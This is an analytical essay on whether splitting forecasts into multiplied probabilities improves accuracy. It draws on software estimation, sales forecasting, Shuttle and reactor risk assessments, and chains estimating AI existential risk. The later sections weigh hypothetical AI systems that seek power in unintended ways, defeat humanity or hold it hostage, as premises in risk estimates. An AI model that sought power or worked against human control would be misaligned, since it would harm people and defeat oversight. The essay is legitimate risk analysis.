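Jørgensen ran no significance tests, because he had designed the study to explore how teams work, and five wins out of seven could easily be chance. The comparison also favoured adding up activities, because teams had about 90 minutes for it but only 60 for a whole-project estimate, and most had little experience of estimating a project as a whole. But several teams that were supposed to consider only the whole project estimated parts of the programming anyway, which would tend to make the methods look more alike.

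Ten of the 14 estimates were too high, perhaps because these projects were smaller than the company's usual work. A team that forgets an activity gets a lower total, so an omission could have made a high estimate more accurate, although it would have made a low one worse. Jørgensen pointed out that the advantage of adding up activities may therefore be greatest where people tend to overestimate.

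Jørgensen also recorded the discussions on video. When teams added up activities, they spent 49% of the discussion working out what the specification required, compared with 31% when they estimated the project as a whole. Some of the benefit may have come from studying the project more closely rather than from the arithmetic. Teams might get the same benefit by discussing each activity and then making a single estimate.

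Neither method made the teams less overconfident. They gave a minimum and maximum for each project and, on average, an 86% chance that the true figure lay in that range. It did so 43% of the time with both methods.

Because the teams added their judgments, a bias shared by every activity could not compound as it does when judgments are multiplied. The software studies suggest that splitting a task can help experienced people who lack a close precedent, but they give no reason to expect that multiplying many judgments will be equally safe.

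### Sales forecasts

Businesses also split a sales forecast into the current level of sales and the change they expect. *Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change* (Tessier and Armstrong, 2015) tested this on sales by American hotels and motels from 1965 to 1970. Even the current level is hard to know. The government's first estimates, based largely on surveys, differed from its final figures by an average of 10.5%. Averaging the first estimates with those from an economic model reduced the error to 4.4%.

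Starting from the better figure cut the average forecast error from 15.4% to 11.0% with one method of predicting change (a 29% reduction), and from 11.2% to 6.2% with another (45%). The forecasts used for comparison also combined a starting level with a predicted change, and differed only in starting from the survey figure alone. The test therefore measured the value of a better starting figure, although Tessier and Armstrong attributed the reductions to decomposition.

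Decomposition may still have helped, since treating the level as a separate question prompted the researchers to look for better data on it. But statistical models did most of the forecasting, so the test provides little evidence about human judgment.

Tessier and Armstrong also cite a 2015 review by Armstrong, Kesten Green and Andreas Graefe, who found 16 earlier studies of decomposition. All 16 reported better accuracy, and the eight that measured the reduction in error found an average of 35%. The results described here are more mixed. Henrion and colleagues found no significant improvement, and neither did Connolly and Dean in one of their two experiments. The 35% average also combines different operations, and the hotel study shows how a reduction attributed to decomposition can have another cause.

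### Forecasting an adversary's decision

Many security and business forecasts concern what an opponent will do. *Adversarial risk analysis* forecasts this by modelling the opponent's decision. A defender breaks the question of how likely an attack is into two judgments: the chance of success the attacker expects, and the lowest chance at which the attacker would consider an attack worthwhile. She can't ask the attacker, so she gives a probability distribution for each. The chance of an attack is the chance that the first number exceeds the second. This calculation compares two judgments rather than multiplying the probabilities of successive steps.

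Ríos Insua and colleagues used a simulation to argue that decomposition gives more precise answers than direct judgment. They assumed that a direct estimate of the chance of attack could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1, which gave it a variance of 0.0556. They reported a variance of 0.0000224 for the decomposed estimate, more than 2,000 times smaller.

The comparison doesn't support their conclusion. They used the same distributions for the attacker's beliefs every time they ran the simulation, so each run was estimating the same number. In the case with no defence, that number is 2/3. Each run used 10,000 random draws, and the sampling error from that many draws has a variance of:

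```
(2/3 × 1/3) / 10,000 = 0.0000222
```

This is almost exactly the variance they reported. It measures how precisely the computer did the calculation. Using a million draws would make it 100 times smaller but would add no information about the attacker. A fair comparison would also have to let the defender's judgments of the attacker's beliefs vary, as different experts' judgments do.

Gomez and colleagues later tested the method on 96 participants in Spain in April 2019. Participants directly estimated the probability of three events happening in the next 30 days: Theresa May calling an election, the head of Coca-Cola announcing a cannabis drink, and Rafael Nadal playing in a hard-court competition. For each event, after giving this estimate, they judged the decision-maker's chance of success and the lowest chance of success at which that person would act. They then estimated the event's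 probability again.

The researchers combined the two judgments by four rules. Suppose a participant puts the chance of success at 0.6 and the lowest acceptable chance at 0.4. The probability that the person acts is then:

```
Always act if success is likely enough:   1.00
Ratio rule:       0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4)     = 0.60
Logit rule:       e^0.6 / (e^0.6 + e^0.4) = 0.55
Uncertainty rule: above 0.5, but closer to 0.5 the less
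                  the participant claims to know
```

The first rule did worse than direct judgment, because it nearly always gives 0 or 1 and gets the worst possible score when it is wrong. The other three did better. But on the quadratic scale, about half of each rule's forecasts scored worse than 0.25, the score for answering 0.5.

The successful rules may have helped mainly by moving bad forecasts toward 0.5. The logit rule, for example, can't give a probability below 0.27 or above 0.73, because both its inputs lie between 0 and 1. Someone who directly gives an event a 0.9 chance scores 0.81 if it doesn't happen, while a forecast from the logit rule can never score worse than 0.53. Gomez and colleagues observed that recombining the judgments seemed to help the worst forecasters and harm the best, and that this effect was strongest with the logit rule.

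The researchers could have tested this explanation by moving everyone's direct forecasts partway toward 0.5 and comparing their scores with those of the decomposed forecasts. Without that control, the experiment can't show that judging the opponent's decision in parts added useful information. The logit rule is also unusable for rare events, because its limits mean it would give at least a 27% chance to an attack that almost certainly won't happen.

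There were also only three events, so a rule that happened to suit one of them could improve up to a third of the scores. The same was true of Hora and colleagues' three quantities.

About 30% of participants changed their direct forecasts when asked again after judging the parts, and the changed forecasts scored better by 0.05 on average. This suggests that thinking through the parts can improve an overall judgment even if nobody combines them by formula. But the experiment had no group that answered twice without judging the parts, and a second attempt may help by itself. Chang and colleagues list asking the same question twice among the known ways of improving judgment.

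### When forecasters choose their own method

Jørgensen told people which method to use, as did Gomez and colleagues. In everyday work, forecasters choose their own method, and those who decompose may differ in other ways from those who don't.

Jørgensen describes a 2002 master's thesis by Kjetil Moløkken that found the opposite of his own result. Software professionals who added up estimates of separate activities were more overoptimistic than those who estimated the project as a whole. But the participants had chosen their own method, and 90% of those in technical roles added up activities while 75% of those in non-technical roles estimated the whole. The comparison between methods was therefore largely a comparison between technical and non-technical staff.

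An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 20 technical and 20 non-technical people choose their methods in those proportions. Technical people underestimate every project by 30% and non-technical people by 10%, whichever method they use. The 23 people who add up activities will underestimate by 26% on average, and the 17 who estimate the whole by 12%. Decomposition will seem to double the error, even though the choice of method doesn't change anyone's error.

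The choice of method can also depend on how well a forecast is going. In the last year of the tournaments, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of the ten principles they had used. Those who cited a post-mortem, a review of what went wrong with an earlier forecast, scored much worse than average. Chang and colleagues thought this was probably because people review forecasts that have already gone badly. Similarly, forecasters might break down only the questions they find hard, which would make decomposition look harmful.

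Among superforecasters, the bias may be in the opposite direction. Numeracy predicted accuracy in all four years of the tournaments, and more numerate forecasters may also be more likely to split a question into parts and calculate. They could be more accurate than other forecasters even if splitting the question didn't help.

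## Evidence from engineering risk analysis, where small probabilities are multiplied

The almanac experiments did not test very small numbers. Engineers have multiplied small probabilities since the 1960s to estimate how often reactors will melt down or rockets will explode. Some of these machines have now run long enough for researchers to compare the estimates with how often accidents have happened.

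### Event trees

An *event tree* starts with something going wrong, such as a power plant losing its outside electricity supply. It then branches at each safeguard, which either works or fails. Every path through the tree is a probability chain, and the analyst adds up the paths that end in an accident. One path might look like this, with invented numbers:

```
Outside power fails                                    0.1 times a year
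Backup generators fail, given the loss of power        0.002
Operators fail to restore power in time, given both    0.05

0.1 × 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.00001, or one accident in 100,000 years
```

The first figure can come from the plant's records and the second from routine tests of generators. The third is mostly expert judgment, because operators have rarely faced that situation. Experts also have to judge how often extreme floods or earthquakes will occur, and how likely several safeguards are to fail together. A full study may contain thousands of such paths and is called a *probabilistic risk assessment*.

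Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, write that nuclear assessments usually treat each reactor separately, as if little outside the plant could affect it, and consider only unintentional human failures.

### The Space Shuttle

*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger disaster, compares estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at about 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

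The managers did not get their figure by multiplying. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes a 1985 NASA safety analysis in which analysts went through worksheets of possible failures and assigned each a probability level. They put a fracture in a booster's case or joints, the kind of failure that destroyed Challenger, at 1 in 100,000. That figure covers a single fault, and 100 faults with the same probability would bring the total to about 1 in 1,000. Yet NASA's chief engineer told Congress after the accident that 1 in 100,000 was the actual risk, and that the figure came from "engineering judgment".

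The engineers' figures were mostly direct estimates too. In a lecture, Feynman (1987) recalled asking three engineers and a manager to write down the chance that the main engines would cause a flight to fail. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200, while the manager eventually said 1 in 100,000. The range safety officer had instead started from the record of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121, or about 1 in 25, had failed. He lowered this rate to 1 in 100 to allow for better parts and inspection.

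| Estimate of the risk per flight | Figure | How people reached it |
|---|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | Direct judgment |
| Working engineers | about 1 in 100 | Direct judgment and launch records |
| Wiggins company, 1979–82 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Risk study, with the booster figure set by a committee |
| Teledyne, 1983 | 1 in 35 | Launch records of earlier rockets |
| Later probabilistic risk assessments | 1 in 234 to 1 in 90 | Decomposition |
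| NASA's retrospective figure for the first flight | 1 in 12 | Decomposition with hindsight |

The retrospective figure comes from *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), which used NASA's latest risk model and 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the danger of earlier missions. The risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights and fell substantially only after the Challenger and Columbia accidents exposed its main causes. A news report on collectSPACE gave slightly different results from NASA's study, with a 1 in 9 chance of disaster on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16.

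These figures come from a model, which can also be used to estimate what a careful decomposition would have missed. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) removed from the model what NASA had learned from the two accidents. The model then put the risk just before Challenger's last flight at roughly 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 10, which is about five times too low, while the managers' direct estimate was 10,000 times too low.

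That comparison favors decomposition, because it assumes a model that NASA had refined over decades. The Wiggins study had data showing that earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically between 1 time in 59 and 1 time in 34, but the committee overseeing it decided to assume 1 in 1,000 for each booster, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative. As a result, the study's lowest figure for the whole Shuttle was about 1,000 times below the retrospective one.

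### Nuclear reactors

The first full assessment of nuclear power, the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). According to Sornette and colleagues, assessments of most existing light-water reactors, the most common type, put the rate between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. Manufacturers claim much lower rates for new designs. Areva's figure for its EPR is about 1 in 1.4 million, and Westinghouse's for its AP1000 is about 1 in 2 million.

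In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (2014, published in *Science & Global Security* in 2016), the physicist Suvrat Raju compared such claims with the worldwide record. By the end of 2012, commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. The eight core-damage accidents he counted (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Greifswald in East Germany, two at Saint-Laurent in France, and three at Fukushima) amount to one per 1,906 reactor-years.

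Other researchers count differently. Benjamin and colleagues include only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which gives about one per 5,000. *Nuclear security* (2016), a blog post about another statistical study, gives one per 3,704. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no comprehensive list that could settle the count.

It is hard to decide whether Fukushima should count as one accident or three. Raju counts three because each reactor also contributed its own operating time to the total. But the usual formula for rare accidents, the Poisson distribution, assumes accidents happen independently, and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns.

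```
P(n accidents) = (λT)^n × e^(−λT) / n!

λ = accident rate per reactor-year
T = reactor-years of operation
```

The table uses this formula to show how likely the record would be if a claimed rate had applied to every reactor in the world.

| Claimed rate | Expected accidents | Chance of 3 or more | Chance of 6 or more | Chance of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 5,300 |
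| 1 in 20,000 | 0.8 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 700,000 |
| 1 in 1.4 million (EPR) | 0.01 | 1 in 5 million | below 1 in 100 trillion | below 1 in 10^20 |

The accident count makes no practical difference for the EPR's figure, but it decides the result for the ordinary figure of 1 in 10,000. Three accidents would be unremarkable, while eight would be strong evidence that the figure was too low. Sornette and colleagues expected about one core-damage event and counted three to five. They called the gap worrying but warned that the numbers were too small to support a broad conclusion.

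Pooling different reactors is also a problem because none of the eight accidents happened at an EPR or an AP1000. Chernobyl and the two Saint-Laurent reactors weren't even light-water designs. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that some nuclear experts think each reactor is too unusual for anyone to assign it a risk. It also reports that statistical studies have almost universally found the industry's assessments too low.

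Raju anticipated the objection by letting the accident rate fall exponentially as the industry gained experience. The probability that the current rate was as low as the EPR's figure was still only about 3 in 10^16. He also allowed for regional differences. If one region is twice as safe as the rest of the world, for example, each reactor-year elsewhere counts as two when estimating that region's accident rate.

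However, Raju assumed that safety had improved at most 50-fold since the first commercial reactors, and the EPR's claimed rate is about 740 times lower than the average he observed. His test therefore can't rule out a new design that is hundreds of times safer. It does show that existing reactors were far less safe than that, so the EPR's figure implies a very large improvement that no operating record has yet confirmed.

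### Missing routes, shared causes and optimistic inputs

Leaving out a route to an accident makes the accident look less likely than it is. Benjamin and colleagues found that earlier assessments had not covered the routes to two of their three core melts. At Three Mile Island, poor control-room instruments kept operators from diagnosing the problem, and at Chernobyl the operators took harmful actions that analysts had not modelled. Counting only the melt from a known route gives a rate of 1 in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the *Reactor Safety Study*'s 1 in 20,000. Counting all three gives 1 in 5,000, so the study may have judged its listed routes fairly well and still been about four times too low overall. An AI risk estimate that follows a single route to catastrophe could have the same fault.

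Shared causes matter most when an accident requires several safeguards to fail. In 1966, according to Raju, General Electric reasoned that each of a reactor's three main subsystems would fail once in 100 years, and so put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million per year. That figure is right only if the failures are independent. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each generator had a 0.1 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exactly 12 failing that year would be about 1 in 85 billion.

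In the invented power plant, one shared cause can account for most of the risk. Suppose that once in 1,000 years a flood cuts the outside power and disables the generators, and that the operators then fail half the time. This adds 0.0005 accidents a year, 50 times as many as the original path. An analyst who left out the flood would miss nearly all the risk, even with a perfect measurement of the generators' ordinary failure rate.

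The same cause may also both damage the core and let radioactive material escape. Analysts typically put the chance of a large release at about 1 in 10 once the core is damaged. Raju counted large releases in five of his eight accidents. Sornette and colleagues don't count Three Mile Island as a large release, and if Fukushima is treated as one accident, that leaves two large releases in six accidents. If the true chance were 1 in 10, two or more in six would happen about one time in nine, so this is only weak evidence that analysts set the conditional probability too low. It is weaker still because Chernobyl, one of the two, lacked a full containment building.

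Optimistic inputs also lower an accident estimate, as the Wiggins committee's booster figures did, and pessimistic inputs can raise it. IEEE Spectrum reports that General Electric once estimated a less than 5% chance of landing an astronaut on the Moon and bringing him home. NASA's administrator ended the assessment effort, fearing the damage if the figure became public. Apollo crews later landed on six of seven attempts. If General Electric's figure had still been right, the probability of that record would have been only about 1 in 10 million.

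NASA may have removed many of the dangers before those flights, but slight pessimism about each part could also explain the error. A mission that needs 100 independent parts to work succeeds 82% of the time if each part has a 0.998 chance of working, but only 5% of the time if each has a 0.97 chance. Ignoring a shared cause would also make the estimate too low, as it did in the permit example.

Benjamin and colleagues suggest correcting for overlooked risks by adding a margin to the calculated risk. The margin roughly equals the calculated risk for a cautious project using proven technology, but can be nine times that risk for a rushed project with new technology. They based these figures largely on launch records. The total risk of early Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, for example, was about ten times the risk from known causes, compared with three times for the American Atlas. Such a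 correction needs a history of similar machines, and it would have done little to correct the managers' estimate of the Shuttle's risk.

### What a few accidents can establish

Challenger was the first Shuttle loss, on the 25th flight. If the risk per flight had been 1 in 100,000, as managers estimated, the chance of exactly one loss in 25 flights would have been 1 in 4,000. At either 1 in 100 or 1 in 10, it would have been about 20%. So one accident was enough to discredit the managers' figure, but not to choose between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10.

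The range of plausible accident rates narrows slowly as accidents accumulate. Three core melts in 15,247 reactor-years are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any constant rate from about one per 1,700 reactor-years to one per 25,000. A record with no accidents can validate a very low estimate only if it is extremely long. To show with 95% confidence that the Shuttle's risk was below 1 in 100,000 per flight, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

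This asymmetry also affects which errors come to light. If analysts put a reactor's risk at 1 in 10,000 and the truth is 1 in a million, a few thousand reactor-years without an accident won't reveal the error. An estimate that is 100 times too low is much easier to catch. The list of underestimated accidents is therefore long partly because underestimates are easier to detect. Apollo exposed an overestimate of risk only because the event given a low probability was success, which NASA attempted repeatedly.

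Engineering also provides little evidence on whether decomposing a small probability works better than judging it directly. Regulators ask for a calculated figure, and analysts seldom record what they would have guessed without the calculation. The Shuttle is an exception, but engineers' and managers' direct estimates of its risk differed by a factor of 1,000. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was about as close to retrospective estimates of the early flights' risk as the later probabilistic assessments were, although those assessments were of a safer Shuttle.

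## Chains of probabilities in estimates of AI existential risk

Engineers who assess reactors can compare their estimates with a few accidents, but no one has scored any AI chain on its final outcome, and the earliest deadline for any of them is 2043. Comparing the chains shows how much people disagree, at which steps, and whether each person's estimates are consistent, but not whose estimates are accurate.

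### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which are AI systems that are "advanced" (they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion), "planning" (they make and carry out plans) and "strategically aware" (they understand what they would gain from power over people).

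| Step by 2070, given all the earlier ones | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
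| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The fifth step is large because Carlsmith thought people might well recover from a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

Critics have misdescribed the second step. Its 80% is the probability that "There will be strong incentives to build APS systems", assuming they are feasible. In an online discussion, one critic described it as the probability that anyone would try to build agentic AI, then accepted a correction. The other 20% mainly covers the possibility that planning and strategic awareness aren't very useful, perhaps because collections of specialised systems do the work instead. Someone could be sure that companies will try to build AI agents and still accept the 80%.

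The wording is vague, though. In the same discussion, one person suggested that spending more than $1 billion a year would count as a strong incentive, while another had something much larger in mind. So two people can give different probabilities for this step without disagreeing about the future.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the premises. Modest increases would have been enough, since raising the first five probabilities to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46% brings the product to 10%. When he tried low and high values for the original premises, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood and whatever was on his mind.

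He also rewrote the argument with three premises to check whether the number of steps had affected the result. He gave 65% to APS systems being feasible, 35% to alignment being much harder, and 20% to a resulting catastrophe. The product is again about 5%, but he had tried to make the versions agree, so this is not an independent check. The short version requires less to happen, so its product should be at least as high as the long version's. It is slightly lower, at 4.6% against 5.1%, but this gap is trivial compared with a range of 1% to 40%.

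### Reviewers and superforecasters

Twelve reviewers, including philosophers, forecasters and AI safety researchers, gave their own probabilities for the premises or close variants of them. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, a ratio of over three million. The median was just under 3% and the mean was about 17%.

In 2023 Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters about the same premises. They first answered separately, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform and updated their forecasts that May. The table shows their medians, along with six of the reviewers' answers. The product column is the product of the six figures in each row.

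| | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment harder | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Loss of power | 6. Catastrophe | Product | Stated overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
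| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% | 9% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |

The lowest estimate, Thorstad's, is so low almost entirely because of his answers for the third and fifth steps. If he had given each 40%, as Carlsmith did, his product would have been 0.7%, about 32,000 times higher. Nate Soares gave the highest estimate. He merged the premises into three and gave 85% to feasibility, 95% to alignment being difficult and 95% to catastrophe, which multiply to 77%.

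The superforecasters and Carlsmith disagreed less about the early steps than their final answers suggest. The superforecasters' medians for the first four steps multiply to 10%, compared with his 14%, so both give a similar chance of AI systems causing a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power. They disagreed more about whether that damage would grow into a permanent loss of human power, which Carlsmith gave a 40% chance and the superforecasters 5%. The last step adds to the gap, but it is partly an ethical question about how bad a future run by AI systems would be, and Carlsmith saw less reason to defer to forecasters on it.

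The superforecasters' overall figure of 1% is five times the product of their medians. This gap can arise even if every forecaster is consistent, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the forecasters' own products. Suppose one forecaster gives two steps 0.9 and 0.2, another gives 0.2 and 0.9, and a third gives 0.2 and 0.2. The median for each step is 0.2, and the two medians multiply to 0.04. But two of the three forecasters have a product of 0.18, so that is the median product.

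### A chain with no deadline

The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog arrived at 2.6% in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares about superintelligent AI. He listed five things that could prevent a catastrophe, then multiplied the chances that each would fail to do so:

```
People build AI that could seize power                 0.90
Ordinary training fails to align it                    0.30
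Better alignment methods also fail                     0.30
No near miss leads people to shut it down              0.40
The AI is able to defeat humanity                      0.80

0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.026
```

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, asked him what period the first stage covered. He replied that it covered any time until the very distant future. His 10% chance that nobody builds such AI also includes the possibility of a global ban, the policy the book recommends. His estimate is therefore low partly because people might take the danger seriously enough to stop.

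The chain covers only misaligned AI. Bentham's Bulldog put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment through other uses of AI at about 8%, three times the chain's estimate. Harms listed other routes to these outcomes that he thought the stages handled poorly, such as a single rogue system holding humanity hostage or people gradually losing influence as they compete with AI.

We can compare this chain with the earlier ones by sorting their steps into three groups. The match is rough because Carlsmith's third premise is about how difficult alignment is, not whether it fails, and because his deadline is 2070.

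| | Dangerous AI arrives | Alignment fails or is much harder | Catastrophe, given both | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 52% | 40% | 25% | 5.1% |
| Superforecasters' medians | 72% | 58% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Bentham's Bulldog | 90% | 9% | 32% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog and the superforecasters both give lower estimates than Carlsmith, but for nearly opposite reasons. Bentham's Bulldog expects people to solve alignment but is more worried than Carlsmith about what happens if they don't. The superforecasters think alignment will probably be hard but expect humanity to keep control anyway. Evidence that alignment was failing would therefore raise the first estimate greatly and the second much less. Decomposition is useful here even if the product is inaccurate, because the final figures alone wouldn't show this difference.

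### Ten steps to transformative AGI

A longer chain, in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), concerns the technology's arrival rather than its danger. It estimates the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be doing nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. The limit is $25 an hour, including any robot body and a share of training costs.

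| Step, given the earlier ones | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
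| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that any ten probabilities are almost bound to give a low product. For the product to be 10% instead of 0.4%, the typical probability would have to rise from 58% to 79%. They defended their result by arguing that the steps were general enough to cover different routes to AGI and that they had adjusted each probability for the earlier steps. For instance, they assumed that a world with AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does, but would also be more likely to regulate AI or go to war over it.

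Their essay was an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. The lowest of these figures is about 25 times the essay's estimate, though the judges estimated the probability of the whole event directly.

Advances in AI since 2023 mostly affect the first two steps, which concern software. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders supported their 60% estimate for algorithms by citing the state of driverless cars and walking robots, and a decade-long failure to simulate a worm with 302 neurons. Anyone using the chain in 2026 would need to review that evidence again. Even if later progress had made both steps certain, the product of the chain would rise only to 1.7%.

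The cost step matters more than the two software steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were unsure by several factors of ten how much computation AGI would need, and they expected hardware to become at most about 100 times more efficient within 15 years. If the cost step and both software steps were certain, the product would be 10%. Evidence about how much computation AI needs to do an hour of human work could therefore change the estimate more than another new algorithm could. It would also affect the chip-production step, which depends on the same quantity.

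Even if all five technical steps were certain, the product would be only 38%, because the other five steps leave a 62% chance that something derails progress. Each year without a major war, pandemic or depression lowers that risk, though perhaps only slightly, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected AGI itself to make war more likely, which puts much of the danger late in the period.

Existential risk by 2043 could exceed the chain's 0.4%, because the chain leaves out scenarios in which an AI system designs a weapon to wipe out humanity. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders noted that such a system would need to succeed only once, so its hourly cost and range of skills would hardly matter. They also expected important progress toward AGI before 2043 and thought transformative AGI rather likely by 2100.

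### Products and direct estimates from the same people

We can test whether someone's estimates are consistent when they give both a product and a direct estimate. The largest set of such answers comes from *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics. He surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Assuming that someone invents AGI, the respondents answered six questions adapted from Carlsmith's premises, with no deadline. They also directly estimated the chance that out-of-control AGI would cause a catastrophe.

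| | Product of the steps | Direct or overall estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 42 respondents, averages | 18.7% | 23.2% | 1.2 |
| The 14 self-described experts, averages | 29.6% | 39.1% | 1.3 |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% | 1.5 |

The direct figure is higher in every row. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders likewise wrote that their product was much lower than their intuition, though they gave no figure for the intuition. But a consistent person's direct estimate should be higher whenever catastrophe could come by a route the chain omits. Carlsmith called his product a lower bound for this reason and would have added a percentage point or two. Lifland's estimate rose from 30% to 35–40% when he included every kind of existential catastrophe involving AI.

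A ratio of 1.2 or 1.3 is therefore weak evidence of a problem with multiplication. Omitted routes could account for the whole difference. The respondents may also have adjusted one answer to fit the other, which would hide a larger disagreement. Most of the reviewers gave overall figures that match their products almost exactly, but they may simply have multiplied, so their figures don't help test whether multiplication is a problem.

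### The dispute over averaging

Bates used 1.6% as his headline figure, rather than 18.7% or 23.2%. To get it from the same survey, he had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiply the answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. The headline figure is the geometric mean of the resulting products. About half of them were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher. He concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

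The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. The average number of civilisations can mislead on that question. If there is a 50% chance of 10 billion civilisations and a 50% chance of none, the average is 5 billion, but seeing none would not be surprising. An AI chain differs because its result is already a probability.

Critics of the essay objected that, for a decision, an uncertain probability reduces to its ordinary mean. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 3% or 33%, independently of the other. There are four equally likely cases:

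```
0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009
0.03 × 0.33 = 0.0099
0.33 × 0.03 = 0.0099
0.33 × 0.33 = 0.1089

ordinary mean  = 0.0324 = 0.18 × 0.18
geometric mean = 0.0099
```

Someone who insured 10,000 people against such a catastrophe should expect about 324 claims, most of them from the fourth case, even though the risk is below 1% in the other three. An insurer who based premiums on the geometric mean would expect only 99 claims and charge too little to cover the actual number.

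The ordinary mean also equals the product of the means for the two steps, 18% times 18%. This holds whenever the uncertainties are independent, and they were independent in the simulation because the computer drew each answer separately. So simulating the uncertainty didn't reduce the average risk. Bates reported that the simple mean of his results was roughly in line with the 15% central estimate of the Future Fund, which sponsored the contest he had entered. His headline figure of 1.6% was lower because he summarised the results with a geometric mean. The 5% of simulations with a risk of at least 50% contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the ordinary mean, which is more than the headline figure.

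If the uncertainties are positively correlated, the mean of the product is *higher* than the product of the means, as in the permit example.

The smallest estimate also has a large effect on the geometric mean. Among the 11 reviewers who gave Carlsmith a usable overall figure, counting Soares's "more than 77%" as 77%, the geometric mean is 1.9%. Leaving out Thorstad's estimate, the smallest, raises the geometric mean to 5.8% but raises the ordinary mean only from 18% to 20%.

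Bates's argument is stronger when someone can find out more before deciding. In reply to critics, he compared the problem to a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire. If the owner learns that one bad electrician wired some of the houses in the area, the risk is either about 50% or about 1%, depending on who wired this house, and it becomes worth finding out. The spread of possible risks therefore affects how much research is worth. Until the owner finds out, the fair price for fire insurance is still based on 10%.

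Some statisticians and forecasters combine different people's probabilities by taking a geometric mean, usually of the odds. The essay's survey can't settle the empirical question of whether this makes forecasts more accurate. That question is also separate from how one person should treat their own uncertainty.

### Direct estimates from panels

Several panels have estimated the final outcome without a chain, but their questions differ enough to make comparisons difficult.

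| Panel | Date | Question | Horizon | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, domain experts | June–October 2022 | Human extinction from any cause | 2100 | 6% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | June–October 2022 | Human extinction from any cause | 2100 | 1% |
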